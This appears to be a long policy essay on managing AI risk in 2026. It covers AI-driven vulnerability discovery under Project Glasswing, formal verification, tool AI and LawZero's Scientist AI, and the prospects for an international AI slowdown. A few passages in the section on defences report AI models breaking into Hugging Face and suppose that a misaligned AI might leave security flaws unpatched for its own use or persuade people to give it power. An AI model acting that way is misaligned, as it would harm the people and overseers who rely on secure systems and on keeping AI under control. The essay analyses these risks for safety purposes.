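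Through Glasswing, Anthropic let defenders use a new model before other people could. This changed the order of access but not the order of inventions, because the capabilities to attack and to defend arrived in the same model. The head start was short, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

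By 22 May, the project had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. But people could not check and repair flaws as fast as the model found them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

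The figures below cover open-source flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), a security site, recorded the May figures for reports and patches, and the later figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled over the same period to about 4,460. Maintainers released about 100 patches a month, so clearing that backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The true backlog may be smaller, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic may not notice every patch.

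VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes, and just 15 new ones in two months when Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why this count is lower than the figure of 629. Anthropic's ledger marks 217 flaws as "fixed", while 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft quietly fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws.

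VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the rest.

Outside evidence also suggests a real change. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI later revised that earlier record upwards and noted that people may also have been looking harder for flaws.

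These figures don't measure how much safer anyone is. VulnCheck knows of only two cases in which attackers used a flaw from the 442 public records that credit Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or the patches may have come in time.

### Why unpatched flaws matter so much

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when both sides get better at finding flaws, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them, independently. The defender patches a share *s* of the flaws it finds. The chance that the attacker finds at least one open flaw is

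1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *sp*))¹⁰⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance of success if the defender patches everything it finds | If the defender patches 90% of what it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | Over 99.9% |

The attacker usually finds nothing when both sides are poor at finding flaws, but almost always finds something the defender missed when both are moderately good. The defender regains the advantage only if it finds and patches nearly every flaw, because leaving a tenth of them unpatched gives the attacker an almost certain way in.

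Real attackers often need several flaws at once, and good security can limit the damage from one break-in, so the model overstates the danger of any single flaw. But it still suggests that money for patching flaws may now do more good than money for finding them. Anthropic has moved partly in that direction. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

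### Proving that software is safe

A search for flaws may always miss one, but a mathematical proof can rule out a whole kind of flaw. In formal verification, engineers state a property exactly, such as "this program never reads memory it shouldn't", and prove that the program always has it. This work used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

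Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the proof impossible.

Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones. A model that makes things up wastes time but can't easily get a false proof accepted.

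The proofs build on fuzz tests, which feed a program many strange inputs to see whether any crash it. A proof can cover every input up to a given size, rather than only the ones a test tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the limit was 64 megabytes, and the proofs assume a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and phones use other processors. People also have to choose the right properties to prove, because a program that never crashes can still show a password to the wrong person.

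### Tool AI

Some researchers want to change the AI itself. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argues that people could get nearly all the benefits they really want without building AI that is better than humans at almost everything. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he identifies the dangerous combination as high autonomy, generality and capability in one system.

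A tool AI lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and high capability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable but does one job and takes no actions of its own. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A system that could answer expert questions on any subject would be general and capable, but people could keep it from acting on its answers.

It is hard to keep a general tool from becoming an agent, because someone can write a simple program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and then carries that step out. In 2024, Aguirre forecast a 95% chance that AI would match humans in agency by scaling up current methods or combining known ones. He therefore wants national and international limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, with checks built into the hardware, rather than relying on developers' restraint. One company can build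 tool AI alone, but preventing everyone else from building agents requires the same kind of agreement as a slowdown.

Narrow tools are already common in science and industry. At the frontier, companies are instead making their general systems more autonomous.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads research at the nonprofit LawZero on a system that would be general and highly capable but have no goals. LawZero says its design is based on the principle that understanding the world can be separated from any preference about what happens in it.

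Companies usually train a model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers people approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that either step might give the model goals nobody intended, because it could copy human drives or learn to seek approval. The proposed "Scientist AI" would instead only estimate how likely statements are to be true. It would treat a piece of writing as evidence that someone made a claim and look for the best explanation of why they made it, rather than learn to imitate the writing.

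Scientist AI's training would also never reward it for the effects of its answers, a property that LawZero calls consequence invariance. For example, if an AI forecasts that a bank will fail, the forecast might cause a panic that brings the bank down. An AI that earned a reward whenever its forecasts came true could learn to cause such panics, but Scientist AI would get no reward for causing them.

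LawZero argues mathematically that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To do serious harm, the system would have to mislead people consistently across many separate answers, and the training penalises that kind of inaccuracy. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

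LawZero also hopes to use the predictor as a guardrail for other developers' agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. The threshold would have to be very low, because small risks add up. If agents took ten million actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, ten would cause harm on average.

So far the case is mostly theoretical. When LawZero published it in July 2026, the experiments to test its assumptions were still proposals. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and testing the main components at scale.

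### Whether the market will choose agents anyway

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that agents will outcompete tools in the market because they can act immediately, without waiting for a person. If a system proposes 1,000 actions an hour and a person takes 30 seconds to check each one, an hour of its work takes more than eight hours to approve. Branwen also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to look at and which experiments to run. If so, LawZero may find it harder than it hopes to separate understanding from action.

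Project Glasswing supports the objection because it gives even defenders a reason to prefer agents. Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws described at its launch without human guidance, and Anthropic attributes the model's power partly to its skill as an agent.

Advocates of safer AI can answer that customers also want systems that don't delete their files or break the law. The guardrail best supports this answer, because a company could buy it and keep using its agents. It would still have to be fast and cheap, and companies might turn it off if it blocked too much useful work. Governments could make agents less profitable by holding developers liable for the harm their agents do. One country could pass such a law alone, though its companies would complain about foreign competition.

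Another answer is that a restriction to tool AI need only be temporary. The Foresight Institute's project on AI futures included a tool AI scenario, and nearly every expert it interviewed preferred that future, at least in the near term. This surprised one reader, because only one of 39 people in a survey he ran on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents. One of the scenario's authors replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution, which would leave people free to build more general systems later. But even a temporary restriction has to survive competition.

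A safer kind of AI protects the world only if it replaces the dangerous kind or helps to control it. If the careful developer in the running example switched to building tools while its rivals built agents, the effect could be the same as if it had stopped alone.

### What defences would do for the careful developer

Defences do more against people who misuse AI than against AI that escapes human control. Secure software would help against both, since an escaped system may have to break into other computers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. But a misaligned AI that already runs a company's network doesn't need to break in. If defenders rely on AI to find and patch flaws, a misaligned system might leave some open for its own use. Proofs are valuable here because people can check them without trusting the AI that wrote them. Nothing comparable yet protects people from a system that persuades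 them to give it power.

Defensive projects can also backfire. Attackers may be able to find a flaw by comparing a program before and after a patch, then use it against people who haven't updated. A developer that feels protected may build AI faster. And the best defensive tool so far, Mythos Preview, is a general-purpose frontier model whose development was funded as part of the AI race.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that misuse accounts for four percentage points of the risk on every path in the running example. This includes the joint slowdown, because today's models would remain in use. If defences work reasonably well and halve the risk from misuse, they lower the total risk on every path by two percentage points.

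| Path | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone races | 20% | 18% |
| The careful developer stays in and spends its lead on safety | 15% | 13% |
| The careful developer stops alone | 21% | 19% |
| All developers slow down together | 6% | 4% |

The slowdown now meets the developer's 5% limit. This combination is the 4% path assumed in the earlier calculations. Every other path is still far above the limit.

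If the developer's attempt to arrange the slowdown still has a one-in-five chance of success, the overall risk is

0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 13% = 11.2%,

compared with 13.2% without defences. The earlier figure of 12.8% counted the benefit of defences only if the attempt succeeded. In fact they would help either way, which is a good reason to start on them before anyone signs anything.

Defences might instead reduce each risk by the same proportion. Cutting 6% to 4% is a reduction of one third, and the same reduction would lower 15% to 10%, still twice the limit. To make the 15% path acceptable without any agreement, defences would have to remove ten percentage points, but even perfect protection against misuse would remove only four.

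## The objection that coordination is unavailable

In the running example, only a joint slowdown combined with defences meets the careful developer's 5% limit, and the developer can't choose that path alone. Critics think this defeats the case for creating new options, because the best ones need rivals to agree, and rivals will not agree before dangerous AI arrives. On this view, counting a joint slowdown as an option is wishful thinking, and pursuing a treaty takes time, money and political influence away from alignment research and security, which would help on the path the world will actually take.

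How much this matters depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and how much it takes away from other work. With defences in place, the careful developer faces a 13% chance of catastrophe if it stays in the race and a 4% chance if everyone slows down. Suppose that trying to arrange the slowdown draws off enough safety work to raise the 13% to 14%. If *p* is the chance of success, the attempt lowers the overall risk only when

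4*p* + 14(1 − *p*) < 13,

which is true when *p* is above 10%. At the one-in-five chance assumed so far, the attempt still helps, bringing the risk down to 12%. At a 2% chance it would raise the risk to 13.8%. Critics who call coordination unavailable are in effect saying that the true chance is closer to 2%.

### Four reasons to expect failure

Some critics think leaders don't want a slowdown. In July 2026, a columnist for Semafor compared the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) cites the technology analyst Rob Enderle, who considers a global pause practically impossible because of economic incentives and national security. The Fudan researchers also think no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities.

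Two governments that both wanted a slowdown might still not trust each other enough to start one. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Anthropic's admission that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, since whoever continues could take the lead. Each side is also suspicious of the other's offers. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the industry analyst Ma Jihua's view that AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Goldstein thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage.

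A third worry, raised by the Fudan researchers, is that a pause among the leading companies would miss thousands of startups, academic laboratories and open-source groups. This matters less if only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, but the others may not be far behind. According to a JPMorgan analysis quoted by Qi, two Chinese models released in the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier. Anyone can download these models, so no treaty can withdraw them.

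Finally, there may be too little time to coordinate. Goldstein quotes Anthropic as writing that earlier verification systems took decades to build. The Fudan researchers expect AI models to go through several generations while diplomats negotiate one agreement. Even in a fast case, governments took two and a half years to get from a general agreement to protect the ozone layer, in 1985, to binding limits in 1987. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, only about two years away.

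The obstacles to coordination need different remedies. Better inspections could build trust, but they wouldn't persuade a government that sees no danger. Controls on chips could limit how many developers an agreement has to cover, as long as dangerous systems still need a lot of chips. A shortage of time makes every other obstacle harder to overcome, though it is also a reason to start now.

### Why half of an ideal can be worse than none

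An attempt at coordination might also do harm by partly succeeding. *The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) shows that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for maximum efficiency, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy. An economy that meets more of the conditions may even do worse than one that meets fewer.

For example, suppose a monopolist makes a chemical. Each unit costs $20 to make and does $40 of damage to a river, which the monopolist doesn't pay for. Buyers would pay $100 for the first unit, $99 for the second, and so on. The monopolist earns the most by selling 40 units at about $60 each, which happens to equal the full cost of a unit, including the damage. If the government broke up the monopoly but ignored the pollution, competition would push the price down to $20 and sales up to about 80 units. Nearly all the extra units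 would do more harm than good. The total benefit (what buyers would pay minus the costs of production and damage) would fall from about $800 to almost nothing. Fixing only the monopoly makes things worse because its high price had been limiting the pollution.

A good slowdown also has several conditions. The careful developer must slow down, its rivals must slow down too, and someone must check that they have all done so. If only the careful developer slows down, the risk in the original example rises from 15% to 21%. Similarly, Gan found that a research lag or a risk ceiling in only the leading country would make the world more dangerous.

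Lipsey and Lancaster showed that a partial move towards an ideal is not necessarily an improvement, so people have to examine each step separately. They did not show that partial steps usually backfire, and in Gan's model, compute floors in the leading country alone cut the risk from 80% to 41%. The critics' preferred path, in which a careful developer races and uses its lead to work on safety, needs the same examination because it also meets only some of the conditions for a good outcome. The objection is weakest against steps that help whatever rivals do, such as patching software.

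### What past treaties suggest

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic activities. It would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the American ones destroyed first, because Baruch's plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while the United States still had an arsenal. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Ma makes much the same complaint about American AI companies, that the leader wants everyone to stop while it is ahead.

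Two later nuclear agreements worked for a while before they failed. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty lapsed in 2026. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and international inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States withdrew in 2018, after a change of president. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

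The great success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Two dozen countries signed it and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Eventually every country joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered. Members agreed to stop trading in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and richer members helped poorer ones with the cost. In 2018, scientists measuring the air reported that someone was producing a banned CFC again. They traced much of the production to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

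The protocol also required much less sacrifice. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reproduces an official American estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring it nearly $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers, even if no other country took part.

| | Montreal Protocol | Nuclear agreements | AI slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of restraint | Small, because companies developed substitutes | Weapons that governments considered vital | Possibly an economic and military lead |
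| Benefit of acting alone | Very large for the United States | Small | Disputed, and possibly negative for a careful leader |
| How cheating shows | In the air, worldwide | Through inspections and satellites | Through chips and data centres, but less clearly in research |
| Pressure on outsiders | Loss of trade | Sanctions | Loss of access to chips |

AI resembles nuclear weapons more than CFCs in the first two rows, which probably matter most. The main advantage for coordination on AI is that a few companies make the best chips, so members of an agreement could refuse to supply outsiders. That threat is weakening. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could legally buy while it built its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent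 says*, 2026).

New START and the Iran deal also show that good inspections aren't enough. New START broke down because of a war and the Iran deal because of an election, not because inspectors couldn't detect cheating. The ten-year postponement in *AI 2040* would have to outlast at least two American presidential elections. Four cases are too few to yield a probability, though, and a different selection would look better if it included agreements like the 1987 missile treaty, which lasted three decades.

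### Experiments with a shared loss

Treaties differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Experiments can vary one thing at a time, although they use students and small sums of money.

Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the group collected €120, an average of €20 each, they all kept the money they had left. If it collected less, they might lose it all. The researchers varied the chance of this loss and ran ten groups at each level.

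| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Average left for a student who paid nothing in a failing group | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. At a 90% risk, cooperation clearly paid, yet half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly. At a 10% risk, failure was the sensible result, because each student would have had to give up half their money to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it.

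In this game, cooperation is the better choice when the share a player gives up is smaller than the chance of losing everything. Many experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI closer to 10% than to 90%. A government that accepted a 10% estimate, and cared only about its own losses, would want a slowdown only if it meant giving up less than about a tenth of what was at stake. That condition might well be met. The Semafor columnist who made the fairy-tale comparison also thought that today's AI could support years of growth even if frontier development stopped.

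*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when people don't know where the danger begins. Each student in a group of ten could contribute up to 20 chips, half costing 10 cents each and half costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students could make non-binding pledges before they contributed.

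Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, even when the loss from missing it could be anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, most groups contributed fewer than 100, which made the loss certain.

The incentives explain why. In a group on course for exactly 150 chips, a student who held one back would lose €15. When the threshold was uncertain, each additional chip between 100 and 200 reduced the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which was worth €1.50 to the group but just 15 cents to the student who contributed it. Even with the 5 cents she got back, she could expect to lose money by contributing a €1 chip, so uncertainty had turned something like a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

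Because nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, governments may struggle to cooperate even if they all accept that such a point exists. Each can tell itself that one more model probably won't cross it. Barrett and Dannenberg found in a 2014 follow-up that groups often cooperated again once the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. Research on which capabilities are dangerous could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, as well as making AI safer.

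Governments could also set a limit of their own, such as the 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A country would know whether it had exceeded that limit. But without a penalty for exceeding it, the limit would work like the students' pledges, which many of them broke.

The experiments may understate the chances of a deal between two countries. Each government would bear half of a shared loss, rather than a tenth as in the experiments, so it would have less reason to leave the effort to others. But the experiments may also overstate the chances, because every student accepted that the stated risk was real, while governments still argue over whether AI poses one.

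### Where governments stood in December 2026

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown two days after the heads of the big AI companies called for one. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that whoever wins with AI wins. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Congress was divided. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident.

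Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that companies that think their technology is unsafe should stop, and that nobody needs to force them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed his remarks from Business Insider in *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). His answer asks each company to stop on its own and doesn't address why the companies wanted a joint slowdown, which was that their rivals would carry on. Trump did announce an "AI Force" to coordinate the response to AI systems that get out of control. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's president, Xi Jinping.

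Before Xi visited Washington in late September, experts expected no deal on the pace of AI development (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026), and the two governments reached none. They did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

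The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

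Xi's statements are warmer than Trump's, but he asks for shared rules and technical standards rather than a slower pace. When reporters asked about the companies' appeal in September, a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In the essay where he proposed pacing, Amodei also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China, which gave Chinese commentators a specific reason for suspicion. The Fudan researchers had warned in June that a company-led pause with no state to enforce it could become a tool of geopolitical competition.

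To try to find common ground, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Under the compact, described in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), countries would agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and that AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

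The compact sets no limit on the pace of development, which may make it easier to sign, but it would have little effect without the two leading powers, the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead but needs both on board. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026) describes American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable, based on Politico's reporting.

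For the next two years, the critics are probably right that political will is lacking where it matters most. Trump's term ends in January 2029, just after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. Unless Trump changes his mind or progress is slower than Kokotajlo expects, a slowdown agreed with China would come only after AI research is fully automated.

### Whether a shock would change the answer

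Carlsmith thinks people who dismiss international restraint pay too much attention to the present political climate. As AI disrupts more lives and evidence of danger grows, voters and leaders may support measures they now reject. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who point out that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War once they took the threat seriously.

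Arms control is a closer example. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union near to nuclear war. By the following August they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so the two countries could build on those earlier talks.

Critics can answer that a shock may just as easily speed up a race. Five months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The AI incidents of 2026 have had mixed effects. The break-in at Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei that the industry must slow down, but it did not persuade Trump. A shock large enough to change a reluctant government's mind might also be the catastrophe itself. It would be reckless to rely on a useful warning,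 but governments will be able to do more with one if someone has already drafted terms and tested ways of checking compliance.

### Whether expecting refusal helps to cause it

Carlsmith warned that assuming a rival will race can help cause the race. Johnson's case against a moratorium depends on the assumption that China would not stop. If Chinese officials take his argument as proof that Washington will never slow down, they have a reason to behave as he predicts.

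However, this reply applies only to governments that would slow down if others did. Trump's remark about winning sounds more like a preference than a forecast, and reassurance about China might not change that preference. Optimism is also risky, since a country that slows down first may be the only one that does. Offering to slow down only if a rival does too avoids most of that risk, and the rival's response is better evidence of what it would do than speculation about its character.

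### Whether part of an agreement would be enough

Carlsmith describes a range of coordination, from restraint that every country accepts freely to restraint that one country imposes on the rest, whereas critics often assume that only a voluntary, worldwide agreement would help. Between the two ends of this range, a coalition could offer other countries a share of the benefits and threaten to cut them off from chips. Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies along these lines in 2024. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have suggested that countries might restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, which would require no treaty.

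Even an agreement that lasted only a few years might also be worth having. Carlsmith weighs the benefit of delay against the lives that safe superintelligence could have saved. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% annual chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. Even if superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on the weight given to future generations. He thinks the first few years of a slowdown could easily achieve that, but is less sure about decades.

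Critics have good answers here too. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, and both superpowers kept testing and building weapons for decades. A coalition that left out a strong rival could give that rival the lead, the kind of harm that the theory of the second best describes. Coercion might start a war between great powers, and Carlsmith himself finds a system based on sabotage dangerously unstable, partly because countries could learn to defend against sabotage. So a partial agreement is worth seeking only if its members can predict what the countries outside it will do.

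Carlsmith takes the critics' point about wasted effort seriously. One of his biggest worries about strategies that depend on restraint is that restraint is unlikely, and he disagrees with advocates who would have the AI safety community all but abandon technical work to campaign for a slowdown. In the running example, an attempt with only a 2% chance of success would still reduce the overall risk if it raised the 13% risk of staying in the race by less than about 0.18 percentage points. A small team that drafted terms and tested inspection equipment might well stay under that limit, but a developer that gave up its whole lead just to open negotiations would almost certainly exceed it.

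## Acting while a better option is sought

People who try to create a safer path still have to act in the meantime, and a failed attempt can leave them worse off. For example, a developer that spends months negotiating may lose the lead it would have used for safety work. The developer has to compare that risk with the risks of the paths it already has.

### The risk of trying

In the original version of the running example, the careful developer's best existing path carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and a joint slowdown combined with defences carries 4%. Now add a cost of failure. If the attempt to arrange the slowdown fails, the developer has used up part of its lead, and the risk is 17%. With *p* as the chance of success, the overall risk of the attempt, in per cent, is

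4*p* + 17(1 − *p*) = 17 − 13*p*.

This is below 15% when *p* is above 2/13, or about 15%. It meets the 5% limit only when *p* is at least 12/13, or about 92%. If failure added four percentage points instead of two, the attempt would need a 27% chance of success to be worth making.

Between 15% and 92%, the attempt is safer than staying in the race, but both exceed the limit. The developer therefore needs a second rule for cases where no option stays within the limit.

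Maximising the chance of ending up on a path within the limit is a reckless rule. Following it would mean making the attempt even if *p* is 1%, when trying would raise the overall risk from 15% to almost 17%.

A better rule is to exceed the limit by as little as possible. This can become an excuse for settling on the least bad path, but only if the developer compares existing paths and leaves out attempts to create a better one. If an attempt has an even chance of success, its overall risk is 10.5%, and the rule favours it over the 15% path. Maximising expected value would often lead to the same choice, but would also take into account the benefits that the attempt delays.

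### Searching without giving up the existing path

The developer can often prevent a failed attempt from raising the risk by keeping its lead and its safety work while a separate team pursues the slowdown. If it keeps both, the risk after a failed attempt stays at 15%, and the overall risk is 15 − 11*p*, so any chance of success lowers it.

| Chance of success | Attempt that uses up part of the lead | Attempt alongside the existing path |
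|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.7% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 5.1% |

Every attempt to find a better option requires some sacrifice, but some of the work, such as drafting terms or testing inspection equipment, requires almost none. People can do most of this work early. Near the end of a race, the developer may need the same engineers for safety research, and every month of negotiation may use up a month of its lead.

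Early work also shows whether a bigger attempt is worth making. Say the developer thinks there is an even chance that its rivals are open to a deal. An all-out attempt has a 30% chance of success if they are and no chance if they aren't. If the developer makes the attempt without knowing which is true, it has a 15% chance of success and an overall risk of 15.05%, slightly worse than doing nothing. But if preliminary talks that take little effort reveal whether its rivals are open to a deal, the developer can make the attempt only when they are. Its overall risk is then 14.05%, the average of 13.1% if they are open to a deal and 15% if they aren't.

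This is why people who disagree about slowing down now can agree to prepare for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, he would have opposed forcing developers to slow down, because the tools for doing so were poor and he thought it was too soon. Even then, he wanted governments and companies to lay the groundwork, since there would be no time for it once the need was obvious. *Introducing Plan A* borrows a similar idea from the economist Milton Friedman, that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

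### Whether this excuses racing

A critic might say that a company that only wanted to race would also claim to be staying in the race while looking for something better. The formula gives this criticism some support. A developer that issues a few statements and raises the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point lowers the risk by only 0.11 points, to 14.89%, yet it can still describe itself as seeking an alternative.

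The calculation also assumes that staying in the race does not affect the chance of a deal, which may be false. Rivals judge a developer's intentions partly by its behaviour, and an offer to slow down is less convincing from a company that is building as fast as it can. If racing cut that chance from 40% to 20%, the overall risk would be 12.8% for a developer that kept its lead and 11.8% for one that gave up part of it. The second developer would be safer overall, even though it would be worse off if no deal were reached.

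Some people would refuse to take part whatever the figures. Carlsmith lists several reasons for dropping out. A developer may find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else would do so anyway. It may want to ease the pressure on its rivals a little, or follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow. After dropping out, it could keep publishing safety research and probably spend more of its resources on it, but it would be working with weaker systems than frontier developers have.

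Carlsmith complains that many opponents of restraint have no answer for cases where humanity can survive only by slowing down. If they admit that such cases are realistic, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". The same criticism applies to a developer that races without seriously trying to make a slowdown possible. A developer that says it is trying would be easier to believe if it published how much it was spending on the attempt, what result it expected by what date, and what lead it would give up on what terms.

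### When to stop searching

In Herbert Simon's model of a house sale, the seller waits for offers and decides which to accept. But someone looking for a safer path has to choose which possibilities to investigate, and each investigation takes time or other resources. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a problem of this kind in 1979.

Weitzman imagined a set of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a known cost of opening it. The searcher opens one box at a time and can stop whenever she likes, keeping the best prize found so far. She works out a reservation value for each box, which is the smallest prize she would already need to have for opening that box not to be worth the cost. She should open the box with the highest reservation value first, and stop once her best prize is better than the reservation value of every box still closed.

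For AI, the prize is a lower risk. If trying a project adds *c* percentage points to the risk whatever happens, and the project has a chance *p* of creating a path with risk *s*, then it is worth trying only while the best available risk is above

*s* + *c*/*p*.

The developer should begin with the project for which this number is lowest. These figures are invented:

| Project | Chance of success | Risk if it succeeds | Risk added by trying | Worth trying while the best available risk is above |
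|---|---|---|---|---|
| International slowdown | 20% | 4% | 1 point | 9% |
| Limits on American companies only | 60% | 10% | 1.5 points | 12.5% |
| A new kind of AI that has no goals | 5% | 3% | 1 point | 23% |

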